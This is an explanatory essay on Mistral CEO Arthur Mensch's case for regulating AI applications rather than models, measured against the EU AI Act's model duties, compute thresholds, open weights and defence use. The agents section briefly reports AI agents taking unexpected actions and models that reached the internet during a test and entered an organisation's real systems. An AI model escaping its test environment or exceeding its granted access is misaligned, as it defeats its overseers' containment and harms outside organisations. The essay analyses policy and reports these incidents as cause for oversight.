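# Arthur Mensch on regulating AI applications instead of AI models

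## Models, applications and the two kinds of rule in the EU's AI Act

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, thinks the law should govern what people use AI for and the products they build with it, as it does for other software. He thinks the models underneath those products need no rules of their own.

Mensch was a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before co-founding Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company trains language models and sells access to them. It also releases many of them as open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Henshall wrote in TIME in 2024 that Mensch had been vocal in the debates over the EU's AI law, arguing that lawmakers should regulate how others use general-purpose models like Mistral's. By then Mistral had raised hundreds of millions of dollars and had agreed to offer its models to Microsoft's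 customers in exchange for computing power. Mensch has a stake in the debate because regulating applications instead of models would place the obligations largely on Mistral's customers rather than on Mistral.

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains both kinds of rule. Some apply to uses of AI, the kind Mensch argues for, and others apply to models, whatever their use.

### One model, three products

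A language model of the kind Mistral sells consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and some code that runs them to produce more text from the text it is given. A game studio could use such a model to write dialogue for minor characters, a recruitment firm could use the same one to rank job applicants, and a medical software company could use it to suggest diagnoses from a patient's notes. All three products would run on the same parameters, but each firm would add its own instructions, data, interface and checks on the output. The products would also differ in whom their errors harm and how badly. A poor line of dialogue annoys a player, a skewed ranking denies applicants jobs, and a missed diagnosis can kill a patient.

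The Act distinguishes models from applications in roughly the same way. Under recital 97, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes one only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. "AI system" is therefore the Act's nearest term for an application. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream systems. A "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market. In the example, Mistral is the provider of the model and the recruitment firm is the provider of the hiring system. Mensch calls a firm like the recruitment firm an "application maker".

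Chat assistants do not fit neatly into the distinction between models and applications. They are applications because they have an interface and paying users, but their purpose is hardly more fixed than that of the model inside them. Recital 100 covers them under a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", which applies to any system that can serve a variety of purposes because of the model built into it.

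### The 2021 proposal and the model without a purpose

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its draft sorted applications by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and allowed a longer list of high-risk uses under strict conditions. Some other systems had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they were talking to a machine. The draft placed no new obligations on the rest.

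The final Act keeps that design. The guide to high-risk AI systems from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains the two ways an application can become high-risk. The first is through existing product law, when the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The diagnosis assistant would normally be high-risk for this reason, under the rules on medical devices. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The hiring tool is high-risk because it falls under employment, and the European Commission's page on that area gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example. The game is not high-risk under either route.

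For high-risk systems, the Act follows the method of EU product-safety law, which Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) describe in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*. The provider identifies the hazards that could arise from use and misuse of the product, rates each by likelihood and severity, reduces the risks that are too high, and continues monitoring after the sale. The provider must also meet requirements on documentation, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act extends this method beyond physical safety to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, but Pouget and Zuhdi found that existing standards gave little usable guidance on how to rate harms to those rights. So even for high-risk systems, the Act's rules on uses were less complete than the comparison with medical devices or machinery would suggest.

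Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the draft did not mention general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT about nineteen months after the draft. By 2023 the gap was obvious, and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, called the proposal a poor fit for what people then called foundation models. The draft assumed a product with one well-defined purpose, whereas a foundation model has many potential uses, each with its own risks.

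The recruitment firm can say what its tool is for, but Mistral can't say what its model is for, except "anything". If the law treats the model as having no purpose, Mistral has no high-risk duties, and the recruitment firm has to answer for the quality of training data it never saw. If the law treats the model as fit for every purpose, Mistral has to meet the requirements for hiring, diagnosis and policing, and the game studio ends up paying for them. Bruegel added a reason against leaving the model out of the law. A model's maker cannot foresee every use, but does know about some risks before anyone uses the model, such as the bias that comes from training on a web written mostly in English.

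In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring model providers to identify risks, test their models and produce documentation. After contested negotiations, the final Act gave general-purpose models their own chapter.

### What the Act requires of model providers

The basic duties fall on every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 53 contains four:

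- technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, which the provider must hand to the authorities on request;
- information for firms that want to build the model into their own systems, good enough for them to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way of respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
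- a public summary of the content used for training.

The information duty addresses the recruitment firm's problem by requiring Mistral to tell the firm what it needs to know about the model. The firm remains responsible for the hiring tool. Fine-tuning the model, meaning training it further on the firm's own data, makes the firm a model provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines.

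Providers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. An open-weights model whose licence forbids modification would therefore not qualify. The exemption does not apply to models "with systemic risk".

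In substance, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

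Under the capabilities test, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total, or ten trillion trillion individual arithmetic steps. The Commission must amend this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. People disagree about whether the threshold is sensible, and Mensch has a view on it.

The Commission designates models using a broader set of criteria. Those in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also lists capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A model below 10^25 FLOP can therefore still enter the category, and some criteria concern its place in the market rather than how its developer made it.

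Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capabilities condition, or of learning that a model will meet it, which can happen before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

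A provider whose model is classified as posing systemic risk has the duties in Article 55 as well as those in Article 53. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Providers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Those that don't use it must show compliance by other adequate means.

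These obligations apply even before anyone builds an application on the model. If Mistral's hypothetical model crossed the threshold, Mistral would have to run the same tests whether its only customer was the game studio or a hospital. This is the feature of the Act that Mensch argues against.

### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The AI Act's rules on models and on high-risk uses were always due to start at different times, and in 2026 the EU widened the gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed them. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, which cover models, or their dates. Its only amendment to the chapter on models concerns the Code of Practice,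 which the Commission now assesses for adequacy but can no longer approve by a formal implementing act.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| The same duties, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
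| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties for AI systems | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
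| New bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

The rules now in force are close to the reverse of what Mensch asks for. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of the most advanced models, obtain access for evaluations, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to its notice on its enforcement powers. The Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as its preferred first step. The recruitment firm has no obligations yet under the Act's high-risk rules, though it must obey discrimination and data protection law. The diagnosis assistant must comply with existing medical device law.

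In some cases, the gap will continue after the new dates. Under the European Union's amended text, a hiring tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Among existing high-risk systems, only those intended for public authorities face a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Older models are not exempt indefinitely.

The omnibus also tied the rules for models and applications more closely together. Whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the duty will work for models whose weights anyone can download without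 asking. The duty is part of the high-risk rules and takes effect with them.

The new bans formally apply to AI systems, but they also bear on how models are made. No one may market a system intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover a system not intended for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" and it lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards listed in the omnibus include output filters, which an application maker can add, as well as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which the model's maker usually does.

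## The argument that law should govern uses

Mensch made the case for regulating applications in a conference talk, a written statement and several interviews, most of them in 2023 and 2024. It amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is a tool, like a programming language, and has no use of its own.
2. Harm arises when somebody uses the tool for something.
3. The application maker knows the use and controls the product.
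4. Whoever knows the use and controls the product should be responsible for making it safe.
5. So the law should place its duties on the application maker and leave the model alone.

Mensch has stated the first two in almost these words. The third fits how he describes an application maker's work, and he takes the fourth for granted.

### The comparison with a programming language

In October 2023 Mensch told the Sifted Summit, a technology conference, that Mistral's models were a tool for developers, "almost as a programming language". He said that people can use a programming language to write malware as well as ordinary software, and that the application maker is responsible for distributing AI systems safely, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

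The next month, as EU negotiators considered rules for foundation models, Mensch responded in a statement that lawmakers cannot regulate "an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He argued that lawmakers ban malware, and people make networks harder to attack, but nobody regulates the C programming language because malware can be written in it. He considered a language model a more abstract way than C to program a computer, and thought nothing in its behaviour justified a new kind of rule. That December he told the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Mistral, that the technology was neutral, "just a mathematical tool", and that people were confusing models with applications (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024, *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)*).

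The comparison holds in one respect, since a model does nothing until someone runs it. But a C compiler only translates instructions a programmer has already worked out. A model may supply knowledge the user lacks, such as how to write malware, which a compiler can't do. Mensch partly concedes this in his remark about abstraction, because a more abstract language takes less skill to use.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, raised this difference in *Protect the EU AI Act*, arguing that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or weapons. It compared the claim that a tool is neutral with the gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. The institute agreed that people cause the harm, but argued that restricting how companies develop and distribute a technology can still reduce it.

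The engine is a weaker example for Mensch than the C language, because EU law regulates some engines separately from the machines they go into. Manufacturers of digger and tractor engines must get the engines' exhaust emissions approved before selling them. Those emissions depend mostly on the engine, so the company that builds the digger can do little about them. A component with no use of its own can therefore have hazards that its buyer can't easily fix, and the same may be true of AI models.

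### A flaw shared by a thousand products

Mensch's third premise is right about the use. On the podcast 20VC in 2024, he called the model a central but "tiny part" of an application. The application maker contributes its own data, feedback from its users and an understanding of what the product should do. In the earlier example, only the recruitment firm knows which jobs it is filling and what makes a good candidate.

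The application maker knows much less about the model. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, a scorecard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that Mistral gave no information about its training data. The Future of Life Institute argued that rules on applications alone would shift the burden onto firms that know less about the model's capabilities and risks. If the training data are biased, the outputs will be more discriminatory whatever the application maker does. The institute added that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised the problem of overburdening application developers on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. The Act's information duty fills part of this gap in knowledge, so at least one rule on models makes it easier for application makers to do what Mensch wants of them.

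The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made the objection in economic terms in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). Under a principle from law and economics, the duty to prevent a harm should fall on the "least-cost avoider," the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Hacker argued that fixing an error once in the model is better than fixing it a thousand times in deployment.

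An example with invented figures shows when this holds. Suppose a model sometimes reveals personal data from its training set, and 1,000 products run on it. Fixing the model costs €500,000. Adding a filter to one product costs €5,000, so filtering all of them would cost €5 million, ten times as much as fixing the model. If one filter in twenty fails, 50 products will still leak data.

Now suppose the flaw is that the model misreads French medical notes, and only 40 of the products handle such notes. Fixing the model still costs €500,000, but fixing the 40 products costs €200,000. At €5,000 per product, fixing the model is cheaper only if the flaw affects more than 100 products. Hacker's argument therefore supports duties on model makers for widely shared flaws, while Mensch's position is stronger for flaws that matter only in particular uses.

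Hacker counted security weaknesses and help with illegal activity among the shared flaws. He wanted all foundation models to meet binding standards, including on cybersecurity and adversarial testing. He cited a study that expected compliance to cost roughly 1% of development costs, even for models somewhat less advanced than the best of the time. A group of researchers, in a policy brief publicised by the Mozilla Foundation, also wanted the original developers of general-purpose AI to have duties throughout its life cycle.

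### Second-order pressure

Mensch has argued that models could improve without any rules on the models themselves. He made the argument in early 2024 on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in the episode *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers*. According to TubeGraph, a site of machine-written video summaries, he wanted regulators to approach AI "from a product safety perspective" and put pressure on application makers, which would create a "second order pressure" on the companies that make the models.

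Under this approach, a regulator requires the recruitment firm to show that its ranking tool works correctly and safely. Mensch compared this to safety testing for cars, according to TubeGraph. It is hard to show because a language model's output is partly random, so one good answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. The firm has to test the tool on many cases and repeat the tests as it changes the product. The tests are easier to pass with a model that is easier to control, so the firm looks for one. Model makers that want the firm's business then have to compete to make their models easier to control, without the regulator ever dealing with them.

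This goes further than the November 2023 statement. In the passage Willison quoted, Mensch supported a ban on malware, which is a binding law on use, but he didn't ask for product-safety rules. Car-style testing would put duties on application makers before anything had gone wrong. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules take the same approach, and its *Recital 166* refers to general product safety law for AI products outside the high-risk category.

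Some scholars shared Mensch's doubts about regulating the technology but preferred a different remedy. Verfassungsblog's *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023) criticised the EU for demanding comprehensive risk assessments while a technology is still in development. It questioned whether legislators could foresee the future of a general-purpose technology and argued for liability after harm occurs. This argument supports leaving models alone but gives less support to Mensch's proposal to test products before sale.

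Second-order pressure is also a possible answer to Hacker. In the invented example, each application maker would save €5,000 by using a model that doesn't leak data. A model maker could spend €500,000 on the fix and recover it through higher prices, since its customers would together save up to €5 million. This works only if customers can recognise the better model and switch to it. The incentive is also weaker for a company that gives its weights away, because it can't charge more for the download.

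Mensch's own description of the market on 20VC raises doubts about whether customers can recognise the better model. He said people use certain models because of their good reputation, as they can't evaluate everything. Asked what developers care about, he named cost, customisation, the freedom to run models anywhere and control over their data. He did not name safety, although a legal duty might make developers care about it. Buyers also can't easily inspect training data. According to TubeGraph, Mensch wanted to allow some transparency about that data but also to protect trade secrets.

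Developers may also find it hard to switch models. The Future of Life Institute warned that in a concentrated market, downstream developers could not avoid the large providers' models, which would leave those providers little reason to improve safety. Mistral's open models give developers another option, so Mensch can fairly say that his company makes switching easier. But the rules for hiring tools are still a year away, so there has been little chance to see whether they change what application makers demand from models.

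Even a working market would fix only the problems that application makers have a reason to pay to fix. The recruitment firm needs fair rankings, but it has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb, because it can block such questions in its own interface. If a model is easy for application makers to control, malicious users may also find it easy to control.

### Mistral 7B and users who need no application

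Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, started this dispute within weeks of its release in September 2023. It had no moderation mechanism and could give detailed instructions for making a bomb. Sifted noted that Meta's Llama, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused the same request. Mensch replied, "It was not a mistake." He argued that the best way to achieve safety was to build a model that could answer any prompt, then have developers instruct it on what it could and could not answer. He accepted that companies like Mistral should give developers the tools to build those guardrails.

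The practical case for this design is that applications need different limits. A company that screens extremist posts needs a model that will read and discuss them, while a homework assistant needs much tighter limits. If the model maker sets one level of refusal for everyone, it will be wrong for some applications. But the design relies on somebody adding the limits. Anyone could download Mistral 7B and use it with no application maker in between. Mensch's third premise doesn't hold for such users unless they count as their own application makers, in which case a user who wants to do harm is also responsible for safety.

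Laws on use can still make it a crime to build or plant a bomb, and the threat of punishment will deter some people. But if the user runs the model without an intermediary, the law can't require one to refuse the request. By the time the police have grounds to act, the user may already have the instructions.

Mensch answered in early 2024 that the danger was small. He told the investor Elad Gil, who had asked about regulation, that evidence was lacking for the idea that language models could help produce bioweapons. Generating text, he said, is "never an enabler of very harmful behavior", and what limits misinformation is usually the ability to spread it, not to write it (Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*). He was more worried about imitated voices and deepfakes, and said Mistral had avoided that kind of generation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are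 neutral, because Mistral had avoided a type of model based on what it could produce, before there was any particular use to judge.

The claim about text was too strong, because text includes computer code. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Mensch himself said everyone needs cybersecurity that can withstand attackers equipped with AI, and that Mistral was developing a product for this. Stronger cybersecurity is consistent with his 2023 statement, which called for stronger networks alongside a ban on malware. But it helps less against a bomb, and it requires every potential victim to keep up with the attackers.

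Rules on models also run into difficulty here because, as Hacker pointed out, users can remove a downloadable model's safety layers quite easily, sometimes by accident. If Mistral had trained its model to refuse the bomb question, the refusal would have stopped casual users more reliably than determined ones. Hacker therefore proposed banning fully open releases of models above a certain level of performance, at least until developers understand how to build in lasting safeguards. Companies would offer those models only through hosted access, where they can monitor use. This would provide the missing intermediary, but it would also prevent Mistral from releasing its stronger models openly, which is how it made its name. Hacker acknowledged that open models help to counter monopolies, but judged that the risks outweigh this benefit once models are powerful enough.

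### Defence customers

Mensch thinks military customers should decide how they use AI. He told AFP in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He argued that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to make such decisions than a technology supplier, and that soldiers know their job and its dangers. He was distancing himself from what he called "ideologues". Anthropic, a US rival, had tried to bar the American government from using its systems for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

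Mistral had a commercial interest in this position. Defence accounted for 10% to 15% of its revenue, with active contracts for the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. AFP noted that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones and other weapons systems.

The remark is consistent with premises three and four, since the ministry knows and controls the use. The conclusion is then that law should govern that use, but the AI Act doesn't. It excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The laws of war and national law still bind armed forces, but none of the duties that the Act will impose for a hiring tool apply to a military targeting system. If Mistral also sells the underlying model to civilian customers, it still has the model-provider duties that Mensch objects to, even though the part of the Act closest to his own approach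 doesn't cover the weapon.

Mensch did accept one responsibility, choosing whom Mistral works with. To do that, Mistral must form some view in advance of how a customer will behave. It also restricts use by contract in other settings. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers who run its products on Mistral's own infrastructure to follow the company's usage policy. So "not our business" describes Mistral's attitude to defence ministries better than its practice with customers in general. An elected government has a claim to make its own decisions that an anonymous buyer lacks, but that claim rests on democratic legitimacy rather than the neutrality of the tool.

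### Agents

The comparison with a programming language is harder to defend now that companies use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and company databases. In a September 2026 statement to AFP, published in Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026), Mistral acknowledged that models become powerful actors when people give them access to tools and some freedom to act. The company warned that negligent deployment of agents had already had serious consequences in recent months. It said safe deployment required suitable computing infrastructure, appropriate oversight and strict separation of access rights. It also accused some rivals of promoting rules that would favour them.

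Two weeks later Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said that systems with many tools are very dynamic and can do things "that you do not expect", so companies need ways to contain their agents. Mistral gives its customers systems to monitor them. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reported the interview. The same month, *Les incidents impliquant des IA se comptent en dizaines de milliers* (Saillofest, 2026) put the number of AI incidents in the tens of thousands and noted that their true extent was unknown.

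Much of this extends the 2023 argument. Whoever deploys an agent decides which files it can open, which accounts it can use and when a person has to approve an action. If the recruitment firm lets an agent send rejection letters without review, it has made a choice about use that the model's maker may not know about. EU liability law is moving in a direction compatible with this argument. Under a directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The rule doesn't cover money that an agent loses, and ActuIA gave the example of JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with the customer.

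But the remarks undermine the first premise. Unlike a compiler, an agent can pursue a task by a route that nobody asked for. Its permissions determine what it can do, and the model's training affects what it tries to do. The deploying company can restrict the permissions, but it may not be able to correct the behaviour behind an unexpected action. Mensch can still argue that the deployer should contain the agent, because the deployer controls its permissions, but he can no longer support that argument by saying that the model is as passive as the C language.

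Some of the incidents also happened before there was any application maker. Constantin described three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its models reached the internet during a test it was running and got into an organisation's real systems. A law on uses could cover this by treating the laboratory as a deployer, which would fit Mensch's charge of negligence against his competitors. But the law would then have to govern what companies do with models before they sell them, which would make it much more like the model rules he opposes.

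One reason Mensch gave AFP in May 2026 for dismissing the idea of AI running amok was that "we always deploy models and systems in environments where we can unplug them". That is reassuring about systems that Mistral or its customers run, but Mistral can't unplug an open-weight model on a stranger's computer.

Mistral now makes applications too. It sells a platform of agents that users can delegate tasks to, and it builds custom AI tools for individual companies. For those products, the duties that Mensch wants the law to impose on application makers would fall on his own company.

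## Compute thresholds and the systemic-risk label

Mensch also objects to how the AI Act singles out some models for heavier duties. He argues that "systemic risk" is badly defined, that training compute is a poor way to find it, and that splitting models into tiers favours established market leaders, which can afford lawyers. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the other two.

### What the label covers

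The complaint about the definition was common in late 2023, when negotiators were planning stricter rules for the most powerful models but had not decided how to identify them. Some thirty organisations from Europe's digital industry told the negotiators that a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). Google warned the negotiators in its paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that the tiers lacked clear definitions.

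The final Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP determines when a company must notify the Commission, but it doesn't explain what makes a model dangerous. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act merges two questions: which models can cause systemic harm, and which of those lawmakers want to subject to extra duties. Under the paper's proposal, lawmakers could still limit the duties to certain models for practical reasons, but the law should present that limit as a policy choice, because the current text implies that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm. One odd result of the current text is that a model can lose the label when stronger models appear, even though its risks and uses haven't changed.

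The biological model ESM3 falls below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses models that could make biological weapons easier to develop, to which access is usually restricted as a precaution. The Act's duty to reduce such risks would apply to ESM3 only if it had the systemic-risk label, and the paper concludes that the current rules don't seem to allow that. It attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and a narrow reading of it in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

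So Mensch is right that the label is unclear, but these critics want it to cover more models, while he wants no model-level duties at all. During the 2023 negotiations, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued instead that focusing on the risks of future, more powerful models drew attention away from harms already happening, such as the unchecked use of personal data and the exploitation of data workers. It still saw good arguments for matching duties to a model's impact.

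### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

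Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, with no particular change in its abilities at that point.

The formula needs adjusting for "mixture of experts" models such as Mistral's Mixtral, so that it counts only the parameters used for each token. Developers also have to decide which training to include. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large initial run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so that nobody has to measure again after each round of fine-tuning. The Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes. That paper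 proposes seven principles for doing the count.

Outsiders often can't do this calculation because companies keep the inputs secret. In December 2023, Hacker believed that GPT-4 was above the threshold, and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others. Three months later, Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) put all available models below it.

Mistral's own models pose the same difficulty. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so it would have crossed the compute threshold at about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Mistral hasn't published the number it used. A good outside estimate wouldn't settle the model's legal status, which depends on what the provider tells the Commission and what the Commission decides. Later models are more likely to cross the threshold. Mensch told CNBC in September 2026 that Mistral was raising the money to train "bigger and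 more powerful models", as Constantin reported.

### How well compute tracks capability

Mensch co-authored DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper (Midha and Mensch, 2023, *Safety in Numbers*). The paper found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text, and that a smaller model trained on more text could do better with the same compute. This favours compute over the number of parameters as a measure, since the number of parameters alone would have ranked the models wrongly. It also counts against a fixed compute threshold, because developers learned to get more from the same number of operations.

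Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example would take only 2 × 10^24 FLOP a year later, a fifth of the threshold. This estimate may not hold for every ability, but even a much slower rate would have made a threshold set in 2023 out of date by now.

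In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Those models may still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be five times over it. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

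Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training. A company can make a product more capable without adding to the training total by letting the model reason for longer before it answers, having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt, or giving it a search engine and a place to run code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, adds that some training compute goes into teaching a model to refuse certain requests, so not every operation adds to capability. Its suggested remedies include reviewing the metric periodically, adding a broader set of evaluations, and concentrating on organisations or on applications, a focus Mensch would welcome.

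Calling the threshold outdated is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the threshold is too low or too high. If its purpose is to pick out the most advanced models, it should rise, because developers keep using more compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the growth at about four times a year. If its purpose is to catch any model above a fixed level of danger, it should fall, because reaching that level takes less compute each year. Hacker wanted it lower from the start. *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) proposed 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered GPT-3.5 and other models already on the market. In Verfassungsblog, Hacker cited a recent Mistral model as a sign that smaller models were becoming more potent. Mistral's efficiency therefore supports the technical complaint about compute, but Hacker took it as a reason to regulate more models.

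In an episode of Unsupervised Learning published on 28 March 2024, Mensch called the duties that come with FLOP thresholds an "ill-directed burden", according to TubeGraph. He reportedly added that Mistral could manage them, since it already tested and documented its models. His objection was that testing a model can't show that a product built on it is safe, so even a perfect measure of model capability wouldn't meet it. A year later he called the Act too focused on technology but "workable", and said regulation wasn't Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (2025).

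### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a trigger that identifies which models deserve a closer look through reporting and evaluation. Compute suits this purpose because developers have to plan it before a large training run and can count it without deciding what "dangerous" means. Testing a finished model would reveal more about its abilities, but somebody first has to choose which models to test in depth.

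Under the Act, a provider whose model is harmless but above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that is below the threshold. The second remedy looks weaker because it relies on the Commission or its scientific panel noticing the model, and the provider has little reason to report it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives companies a definite cutoff, while the rest of the classification test is unclear.

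In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission relied more on compute, using a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argued that both thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that law should not favour one technical method over another. It also warned that compute may soon be a poor proxy for risk.

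The Act also requires the Commission to keep the filter up to date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The digital omnibus that July did not change the threshold. A first filter that catches nearly every new large model no longer narrows the field much, and the defence that thresholds are adjustable holds only if the Commission is willing to adjust them.

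### Who can afford the lawyers

In the 2024 interview, according to TubeGraph, Mensch said that directly regulating the technology helps large companies, partly because they can send "an army of lawyers" to influence regulators and standards bodies. Standards bodies turn phrases like "state-of-the-art" evaluation into specific tests, and a company with more staff can attend more of their meetings.

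A high threshold is also meant to limit compliance costs for small firms. Bruegel argued for such tiers in 2023 because developers of the largest models tend to be larger companies that can better afford intense regulation, and because a small firm with few customers will usually do less damage if something goes wrong. The Stanford CRFM (2023) proposal for the Act also had two tiers, and the disclosure duties in the lower tier would cost companies very little.

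Hypothetically, if the systemic-risk duties cost a fixed €5 million per model, a start-up that spends €5 million on a small model would stay under the threshold and pay nothing. A challenger that spends €100 million and just crosses the threshold would pay an extra 5%, while a company that spends €2 billion would pay an extra 0.25%. The threshold therefore protects the smallest firms, but among the firms above it, the smallest challenger bears the heaviest burden relative to its spending.

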